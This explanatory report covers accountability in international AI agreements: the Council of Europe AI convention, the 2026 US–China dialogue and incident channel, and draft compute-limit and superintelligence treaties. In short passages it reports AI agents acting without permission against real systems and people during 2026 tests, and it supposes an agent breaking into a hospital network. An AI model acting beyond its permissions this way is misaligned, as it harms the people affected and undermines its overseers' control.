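# Accountability in international AI agreements and joint AI safety research between states

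## What does accountability mean in an agreement between states?

Governments negotiate over artificial intelligence because the harm an advanced AI system does can spread beyond the country that built it. Developers in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, but the risks reach everyone. Governments worry about accidents, misuse (such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack), and systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab,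 Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

States have two broad ways of dealing with each other's AI. They can exchange promises and agree in advance what happens to a state that breaks one, or they can jointly fund AI safety research and let everyone use the results. The promises depend on accountability, which the public administration scholar Mark Bovens called one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*.

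### The four parts

Bovens defined accountability narrowly, so that one can check whether it exists in a given case. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which is a specific person or body, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005), which is about states and international organisations, starts with the standards used to judge conduct. Together, these descriptions give accountability four parts: a standard, a duty to give an account, a body that judges the account against the standard, and consequences for falling short. An accountability clause is a treaty provision that obliges a party to explain its conduct to a named body, which can judge it and attach consequences. A party is a state, or a body such as the European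 Union, that has agreed to be bound by the treaty.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks that without the possibility of consequences, an actor is only providing information, without any commitment. Only the possibility is needed, so a clause that never leads to a penalty may still be working well. But the capacity to respond must exist beforehand. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct" in the concept.

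Grant and Keohane also require both sides to accept the standard and the judge's right to apply it. A state that uses force against a rival on its own judgement may constrain the rival, but it doesn't hold the rival accountable in this sense, because the rival never agreed to the rule or the judge. No one starts out with the authority to judge states, so states have to create it by consent, usually through a treaty.

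Accountability comes after the fact, so it prevents harm only when actors expect to be judged. The AI accident that people fear most might leave nobody able to judge those responsible. A sensible clause therefore applies to something that happens before the harm, such as the training or testing of a model. National rules mostly apply later, to how a system is used. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that prohibitions addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

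### Two promises compared

Suppose two states promise to "develop AI safely", and two others promise to "declare every training run above a set size within 30 days". A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and the usual measure of its size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Part | "Develop AI safely" | "Declare every training run above a set size within 30 days" |
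|---|---|---|
| Standard | Each party can read "safely" in its own way | A number and a deadline, once the text defines a run |
| Duty to give an account | None | The declaration itself, but no duty to explain it or answer questions |
| Body that judges | None | None |
| Consequences | None | None |

The precise promise is better, but it still has only half of what it needs, and even its standard has gaps. It leaves unclear whether the thirty days begin when the run starts or when it ends. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a disagreement over whether to count only the main training phase or also the computing used to improve and run the model afterwards. A developer could exploit either gap without lying.

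Drafters like training compute as a measure because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and depends on hardware that outsiders can detect and count, and that comes from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations; a Californian law of 2025 uses 10²⁶. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. A precise promise about compute also gives a judge something to rule on, but compute is only a proxy for what the parties care about, so a party could declare every run on time and still build something dangerous.

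To complete the promise, the drafters would have to say who receives the declarations, who may question them, and what happens if one is false or missing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, gives an example of such terms. It lets any party raise a concern about another's compliance. An executive council then decides whether a violation occurred, and if so, it can demand extra monitoring or restrictions, or make the violator give up AI hardware.

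Recent commitments between the United States and China look more like vague promises than accountability clauses. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents (quoted in IANS, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two states would have a place to give an account, but the announced wording does not define an incident, oblige either side to report one, or provide for anyone to judge the report. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. That is at least the beginning of a standard, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. A working channel could still matter a great deal in a crisis.

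### Neighbouring terms

Responsibility concerns who has which duty. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) uses the word "responsibility" only for explicit obligations defined in advance, whereas accountability begins when somebody asks how the actor carried them out. In international law, "state responsibility" means the rules on when a wrongful act counts as a state's own and what the state then owes.

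Liability is legal responsibility for harm or misconduct, often with a duty to pay compensation. A state that files its declaration two months late may have harmed nobody and owe no damages, but it still owes the treaty body an explanation.

Transparency means that information is open to view. Bovens calls it necessary but not sufficient for accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to examine it.

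Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it gives one party "greater confidence that the other is following the agreed-upon rules". Inspectors can establish that a training run took place and leave others to decide whether it broke the treaty.

Enforcement means making the consequences happen. The body that judges often lacks this power. In many countries, for example, an audit office can expose waste, but only parliament can put pressure on the minister.

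### How a state becomes bound

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A political declaration can look similar, but its signatories do not intend to create legal duties. Their intention determines whether the text is a treaty, and the title is only a hint of it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* cites the 1992 Rio Declaration as a text whose name signalled aspirations, and the 1984 British–Chinese Joint Declaration on Hong Kong as a treaty. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is also a treaty.

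A state usually becomes bound by a treaty in stages. Negotiators agree on a text and a representative signs it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet oblige the state to carry it out, only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The government then seeks whatever approval its constitution requires and deposits a formal document of ratification. The treaty enters into force when the conditions it sets are met, often once a fixed number of states have consented, and the ratifying state then becomes a party. Routine agreements between two states can skip most of these steps and become binding on signature. A state that took no part in the negotiations may be able to join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

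From then on, under the United Nations convention, the party must perform the treaty in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state can exempt itself from particular provisions by making a reservation when it joins, unless the treaty forbids this or the exemption conflicts with the treaty's purpose. Drafters who want every party to face the same checks should therefore forbid reservations to them. A treaty also places no duties on a state that has not joined, unless that state consents to them. This is a serious problem because data centres can be built almost anywhere.

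A declaration is easier to obtain than a treaty because it does not have to pass through a legislature, and it can still provide some accountability. Grant and Keohane expect standards without legal force to work chiefly through reputation and peer pressure. The strength of that pressure depends on how much a government minds embarrassment and on what it would gain by breaking its word, which could be a great deal with frontier AI.

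### States promise, companies build

All of this binds governments, but private companies build most frontier AI, and they are not parties to treaties between states. Grant and Keohane write that, in traditional international law, firms are subject to the laws of the states that have jurisdiction over them. So a treaty duty to declare training runs has to be carried out through national law. The government enacts a statute or a licence condition, the company reports its run to a national agency, and the government sends a declaration to the treaty body. If the company hides the run, it has broken national law. Whether the state has also broken the treaty depends largely on how much care it owed, which lawyers call due diligence.

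Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company that violates an agreement acted alone or with its government's approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using reporting duties as a partial test. A host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own territory sooner than an international inspector would, so its failure to report it could suggest complicity. This inference is weaker where the government knows little about what its own industry is doing.

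Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and research their risks. Scholefield and colleagues list such institutes, or close equivalents, in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, though their names vary and change. An institute could receive and check company reports, but it would often need new powers to do more. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that almost no government evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The survey did not cover the United States or China, and a treaty on frontier AI would depend most on their national laws.

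### Racing and the two remedies

Competition makes it hard for governments that share these fears to be careful at home without an agreement. Suppose two states have companies that are close rivals, and thorough safety testing delays each new model by three months. Each state would rather both tested than neither did. But a state that tests alone falls three months behind its rival and may never catch up. So each cuts back on testing, even if neither is reckless, and both end up with a danger that neither wanted. This is racing, which means developing AI faster and less safely than the competitors would choose if all could be held to the same restraint. Scholefield and colleagues count this pressure among the main reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to national regulation alone, and it has also been modelled mathematically.

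The fear of being cautious alone is easy to find in public statements. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, urged the United States and China to pace AI development, but both presidents seemed uninterested (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). On 6 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a pause by the American industry alone but said he would support one that was global, verifiable and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He said the chances of China joining were "very low", "but we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). Anthropic profits from carrying on and so has its own reasons to set such a condition, but one would also expect it from any competitor in a race.

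What accountability requires depends largely on how a government would act if it were certain that its rival was being cautious. If it would gladly be cautious too, the problem is doubt, and good verification could solve most of it. If it would instead try to pull ahead while its rival was testing, proof of the rival's restraint would make cheating more tempting, and only consequences for cheating would help. Public statements are poor evidence of which description fits Washington or Beijing, so a prudent treaty would allow for both.

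Accountability clauses discourage states from breaking promises. How well they do this depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. A severe penalty that a cheating state faces one time in ten may deter no better than a mild one that is certain. The clauses also make keeping a promise less risky for a state that expects to learn early of a rival's breach and to have an agreed response to it.

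Joint safety research, which two or more states fund, staff or direct together, reduces what a state gives up to be safe. If researchers found a way to do the three months of testing in two weeks, a cautious state would lose only two weeks of its lead, and it might accept that even with no promise from the other side. A state that has signed nothing could use the method too. But nothing obliges anyone to use the method, and a developer might use the time saved to go faster.

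Joint research could also make better clauses possible. Scholefield and colleagues describe AI model testing as an immature science, and they cite the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. "Develop AI safely" fails as a standard partly because no council could rule on a quality that nobody knows how to measure. If research produced a test that rival states both trusted, a council could rule on whether a system had passed it.

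## What do existing international agreements on AI require?

The most detailed international agreement on AI is a European-led treaty on human rights, which has not yet entered into force. The United States and China have made each other a few promises, which officials announced after three summits in 2026. No existing international agreement on AI has a council that could rule on whether a system has passed a test.

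### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In Vilnius, it opened for signature a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). This kind of treaty sets out general duties and leaves the detail to national law and later agreements. Eleven non-member states joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but China did not.

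The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that the convention is intended to make states apply their existing human rights obligations to AI systems, from design to retirement, and not to create new rights. An AI accident that killed people would affect human rights, so the convention is relevant to safety. But it contains no compute threshold, no list of dangerous capabilities and no duty to declare a training run.

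### Duties at home

Most of the convention's accountability provisions concern what a government does inside its own country. Article 9, "Accountability and responsibility", requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to ensure accountability when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers its present laws good enough can therefore keep them. Those who build and use AI answer to national courts and authorities. The explanatory report's examples of these measures include civil and criminal liability, and ways to trace a decision back to a particular person or organisation.

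Article 14 deals with remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Each party must ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented, given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, shared with the people affected in enough detail for them to contest a decision. For instance, someone whose visa application was refused because of an AI system's assessment should be able to learn enough to challenge the refusal, and to complain to an authority. However, a party must provide these remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations already require them and its domestic legal system allows them. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards and requires parties to try to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

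Article 16 is the part of the convention most relevant to AI safety. Each party must have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks throughout a system's life. These must include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each government decides which tests are appropriate and what counts as failing them, so two parties could set very different standards and both comply.

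Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance. The body must act independently and impartially, and have the necessary powers, expertise and funding. This is a demanding standard for governments whose AI testers have no power to act on their findings, as is usual in the survey by Schwab and colleagues. The explanatory report softens the standard somewhat because it allows the body to be an existing regulator, or a unit inside a government department if it has enough distance from those it oversees.

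### Duties to the other parties

Article 24 also requires each party to report on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and companies, first within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of all the parties, which decides their format and how to handle them. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so one government could hold out for a lenient process.

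The Conference can identify problems, hold public hearings and make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention. The explanatory report describes these recommendations as not legally binding, though parties should take them into account in good faith. Article 23 does not give the Conference power to carry out inspections, demand documents or declare a party in breach. It can restrict the participation of a state that has left the Council of Europe over a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles, but this penalty is unrelated to the state's handling of AI.

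If two parties disagree about what the convention means or whether one of them has followed it, Article 29 obliges them to seek a settlement by negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". They can take the dispute to the Conference only if both agree, and the Conference then has a consultative role. Neither party can force the other to go before a court or arbitrator.

Suppose a company in one party's territory is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a hospital network in another party's territory. Patients there could use whatever complaint procedures either country provides. Their government could open negotiations with the company's government, which would have to take part in good faith. If the talks failed, the patients' government could ask the Council of Europe's Secretary General to convene the Conference. The Secretary General may do so whenever necessary,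 but is required to only if a majority of the parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers requests it. The Conference might then recommend that the company's home state supervise its developers more closely. The convention provides no further step if that state ignores the recommendation.

### Companies and exemptions

A party must apply the whole convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3 lets it either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the convention, and can change it later. Under the explanatory report, voluntary measures are one way to meet the duty to address the risks. A government asked to account for a frontier developer's conduct could therefore point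 to the developer's own voluntary commitments.

By 23 October 2026 three signatories had filed declarations, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database. The European Union will apply the convention's obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in its territory, mainly through its AI Act. Norway will also apply them to private companies. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead. The United States does not have to choose until it ratifies.

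The convention forbids reservations, apart from a limited one for federal states. But it contains broad exemptions that every party can use without making a reservation:

- *National security.* A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. According to the explanatory report, this holds whoever carries them out, so it can cover a private developer's work for an intelligence agency. Such activities must still comply with international law, and a system with both civilian and security uses stays covered for its civilian ones. The convention doesn't appoint anyone to check whether a government has invoked security honestly.
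- *National defence.* The convention does not apply to defence matters at all. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work.
- *Research and development.* The convention does not cover work on systems that nobody has yet made available for use, unless testing takes place in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

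The research exemption may be the most important of the three for frontier AI, because it leaves out most training and much laboratory testing, when a developer could still stop before doing harm. The exception for dangerous testing narrows the exemption. In 2026, agents acted against real systems during tests, which would arguably have brought those tests within the convention, but only because something had already gone wrong. Article 25's duty to exchange information about AI risks, where appropriate, still applies to exempt research. It expressly covers risks that arise in research, so parties could use it to share warnings about models still in the laboratory.

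### Not yet in force

According to Overheid.nl, twenty states and the European Union had signed the treaty by 23 October 2026. Fifteen of those states belong to the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

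The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts toward the five but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. The convention would then take effect a little over three months later. If the last of the four ratified on 15 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first national reports might not arrive until the spring of 2029.

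The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. China could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it. A party can leave on three to four months' notice, which is less time than a diplomatic dispute usually takes.

### Can a framework be tightened later?

Critics object that compliance with the convention depends on reporting. Each government describes its own conduct, in a format it helped choose, to a meeting of other governments that must soon submit their own reports and so have little reason to be severe. The national oversight bodies could be stricter, but each has standing to judge only its own country.

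Defenders reply that a framework convention is designed to be tightened later. The preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues, and the drafters expected states to make major changes through protocols, which are additional treaties attached to the main one. They also expected that governments that began with light measures for companies would develop their approach over time. Starting with general duties brings in states that would refuse a strict text, and gives them a regular meeting at which to negotiate the next text.

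States have added obligations to existing conventions before, at very different speeds. The Council of Europe opened its data protection convention for signature in 1981, and it entered into force in 1985. A protocol requiring independent supervisory authorities followed only in 2001, and a general modernisation in 2018. States agreed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. An AI protocol would have to follow about as quickly as the Montreal Protocol did to be of much use, since AI develops too fast to wait twenty years.

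Some of the convention's weaknesses would also be hard to remove. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so any party can block it. A protocol avoids this veto, but a government that dislikes stricter checks can decline to join. And because the defence exemption comes from the organisation's statute, a later protocol probably couldn't bring military AI under the convention. States can build on the text, as its defenders say, but only with new consent from the governments whose conduct most needs checking.

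### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said in answer to a question at a daily briefing that the US and Chinese presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. As reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo called on both countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but gave no date, agenda or list of participants. The two governments had discussed AI before, including at official talks in Geneva in May 2024.

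The White House's summary of the same visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths, soybeans and the reopening of China's market to American beef plants. It also announces two new standing institutions, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. So the two presidents could set up joint bodies when they wanted to, but neither government announced one for AI.

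China had made no further public comment on the talks by late July, according to Quartz (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, warned that this silence let the United States shape much of the agenda.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced the incident channel and the dialogue, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). However, Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control.

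The White House also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. If a later agreement used the term without defining it, one government could argue that an accident with an ordinary AI agent was not covered.

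If an AI agent from one country began attacking computers in the other, a quick explanation over the channel might stop the victim from treating it as a deliberate attack. But the channel does not oblige anybody to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs. To avoid unanswered calls about AI, the two governments could define what counts as an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, and name officials who must respond at any hour.

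Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments also need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Without them, an endorsement by the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". An official who receives a call about a runaway agent must know which laboratory to contact and have the authority to make it act.

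### The Shenzhen statement

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day. He gave three versions of it, using "SI" for super intelligence: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"; SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"; and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

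These promises differ substantially. Suppose a commander launches an operation with a thousand drones, and an AI system then picks their targets without human approval. This breaks the first version, because the AI is making military decisions alone, but it satisfies the third, because a human launched the operation. Whether it satisfies the second depends on whether choosing a target counts as a "major" action. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean ordering an attack, approving it, or only watching with the power to stop it.

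On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) begins with the overall relationship, reporting that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" and that Xi stressed the need to carry out what the leaders had already agreed. The action plan could be a good place to define human involvement in writing. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Any of Bessent's versions would extend that principle beyond nuclear weapons to decisions that are far more numerous and harder for outsiders to observe.

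In remarks reported by AsiaOne, Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement, but that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The reported remarks did not cover the incident channel or whether the dialogue had met by its November deadline. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

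The table scores the convention and the incident channel on the four parts of accountability. For the convention, it assumes that enough states ratify.

| Part | Council of Europe convention | US–China incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Partly: binding duties, but general ones with wide exemptions | No: no announced definition of an incident |
| Duty to give an account | Yes: a report within two years, then periodically | No: a place to report, but no announced duty to do so |
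| Body that judges | Partly: the Conference can make recommendations but not binding rulings | No |
| Consequences | No, apart from embarrassment | No, apart from the other side's reaction |

### The split over global rules

In September 2026, more than 20 leaders called for AI testing, incident reporting and possibly a new UN-backed body. Tests could provide a standard, incident reports would give an account of what went wrong, and the new body might judge whether the standard had been met. Consequences would still have to come from elsewhere, such as trade measures or access to chips.

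The case for such rules is strongest for countries that host no frontier developer, since they share the risks but cannot regulate the companies creating those risks. A global body would give these countries a say, which they lack in talks between the United States and China. They also would not have to rely on two rivals to report each other's accidents.

China supports a global approach, at least in principle. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative backed UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's stated reasons are fairness and access for developing countries. It would also benefit from a forum where every state has a voice, because it could use it to challenge the American export controls that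 limit its supply of advanced chips. China may not provide the access it advocates, as Quartz reported that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to the country's most capable models. It would also find it much harder to let foreign inspectors into its data centres than to support a UN institution.

The United States opposes new international oversight bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He argued that bureaucratic management would not bring about a good future with AI, and appealed instead to the sovereignty of nations. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had said that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to influence their standards. Bessent's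 remarks in November 2026 suggest a further reason for the opposition, which is that if the American lead is the best protection, anything that slows American developers is a danger.

Some of these objections are reasonable. A body with nearly 200 members would probably act slowly, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. But sovereignty is a weak argument against rules on cross-border harm, because a state harmed by AI from abroad has sovereignty too. Relying on a lead in AI also does little to prevent accidents in the leading country's own laboratories.

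In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies and researchers can use the Dialogue to compare their approaches, but it currently has no power to bind or judge anyone, and its mandate excludes military AI.

States are probably closest to agreement on reporting incidents. The leaders called for it in September, the convention provides for exchanges of information about risks, and the United States and China have announced a channel for incident reports. The two governments could add a definition of an incident and a reporting deadline without creating the kind of new body that the United States opposes.

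## What would draft treaties on advanced AI require?

Researchers have drafted treaties far stricter than any that governments have signed. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban AI systems trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues reviewed such proposals and added their own, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes would examine large models during development, and governments would pause any model that an institute judged too dangerous. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone building AI much smarter than humans until researchers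 know how to control it, which they think could take decades.

Two of the drafts consist of numbered treaty articles. The conditional treaty is a list of provisions about two pages long, so some of its gaps may be there only because it is short. The table gives thresholds in operations of training compute.

| Clause | Compute cap (Miotti) | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) |
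|---|---|---|---|
| Core duty | Ban AI above the cap, and human-level AI at any size | Pause any model that an institute finds unacceptably risky | Ban superintelligence and work that materially advances toward it |
| Thresholds | Ban above 10²⁴; national regulation above 10²¹ | One threshold, with the number left to the institutes | Ban above 10²⁴ (10²³ for retraining an existing model); approval needed above 10²² |
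| Who declares what | States: large concentrations of AI hardware | Cloud companies: how much compute each customer uses | States: every run above 10²², before it starts, and a register of chip clusters |
| Who judges | Yearly meeting of the parties, until they create an agency | AI safety institutes | A technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and an Executive Council |
| Inspectors' access | Left to a later protocol | Models' inner workings; site inspections | Training code, data and copies of the model; continuous checks at large chip sites |
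| Named consequences | A report to the UN Security Council | A pause for the model; none for a state that refuses to impose it | Extra monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Left for later | The agency and the rules for inspections | The threshold, how to count compute, and testing standards | Exact definitions of AI chips and many monitoring methods |

### What each draft forbids

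Under Miotti's draft, each party would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above 10²⁴ operations of compute. For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations, each party would require developers to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Parties would also ban AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks, however little compute went into it. The draft contains no test for whether a system has reached that level.

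Three years later, the ban on possession looks unworkable. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and developers have released many of them for anyone to download. No government could recover all the copies. Miotti also defined an operation as a 32-bit calculation, but developers now often train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so a company could argue that most of its training doesn't count.

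Scher and colleagues avoid both problems. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10²³ operations. Operations in every format count, and a "training run" includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. New training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, a limit about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

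Limits on hardware would help enforce the limits on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen such chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the threshold for approval, but about two years to perform 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but evading the ban would be slow.

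The agreement would also restrict the design of more efficient AI chips and research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal, and the technical body could authorise larger runs for uses it considered safe. Because it would be hard to prove that a company meant to build a superintelligence, the agreement would treat unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to do so.

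The conditional treaty doesn't specify a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals for international thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread, and they say the right level needs further research. They make no exception for an international research laboratory, which several other proposals would allow to train larger models than anyone else. All three drafts would cover military AI, which the Council of Europe's convention leaves out.

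### Who would judge

An Executive Council would make the main decisions under the superintelligence agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself. Scher and colleagues address this by having both countries run their own checks, with access to everything the technical body learns. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could also act alone, and the other parties would have promised not to retaliate against measured action.

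Between the United States and China, this would work more like deterrence than accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense. They would have agreed on the rules, but each could escape any judgement except the other's. All other parties would answer to a council on which they initially had no vote. Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and can change the rules quickly. Governments outside it might still hesitate to accept limits that two competitors could revise without them.

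Under the conditional treaty, AI safety institutes would judge the models. Secrecy may prevent an institute from looking inside models built in other countries, according to research that Scholefield and colleagues cite. In that case, the American institute would judge American models, and the other parties would have to accept its results. China had no official national institute when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The draft does not say what happens if two institutes disagree.

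Miotti's draft would commit the parties to negotiate in good faith to create an agency. Until they do, they would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the treaty and its thresholds. They would report suspected dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two small states could bring it into force without the United States or China.

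### One training run under the three drafts

Suppose a French start-up plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²² operations, which would take 16 H100 chips about nine days. Suppose also that France is a party to all three treaties and that the institutes have set the conditional treaty's threshold at 10²² operations.

Under the superintelligence agreement, France must tell the technical body before a training run begins, and give the body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors visit the site and check the code against a list of approved methods. Both must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse, and the text does not limit their reasons. France could complain, but only to a council made up of the same two governments. During the run, the technical body can request copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or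 behaviour.

If the company starts without approval, France must stop the run and report it. If France lets it continue, the Council can order the penalties listed in the table. Under the presumption about intent, this nine-day run would arguably count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though Scher and colleagues write that models of this size have so far appeared harmless. Any use of force must be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out force here.

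Under the conditional treaty, France's own institute is the main judge. If the start-up rents its chips, the cloud company reports the start-up's compute use to a designated authority. The institute tests the model at intervals during development, while accredited private auditors check the start-up's security and management. The institute may also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are below a set level. If the institute finds the risk unacceptable, France must ensure that the start-up pauses. Scholefield and colleagues name no penalty if France fails to do so.

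Under the compute cap, the start-up must convince French regulators that it follows suitable safeguards, because its run is above 10²¹ operations. France must declare large concentrations of AI hardware, but Miotti gives no figure for "large", and 16 chips may not qualify. No foreign government has to be told about the run unless someone suspects that the system is highly dangerous.

If the run were a hundred times larger, just above 10²⁴ operations, France would have to forbid it under the compute cap. The superintelligence agreement would also require this unless the technical body had granted an exception. Under the conditional treaty, the start-up could go ahead with the same tests as before.

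### How quickly do fixed limits age?

With a fixed limit, a company knows in advance what it may do. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about what words mean. However, a compute limit loosens over time as algorithms improve, unlike the 150-kiloton limit.

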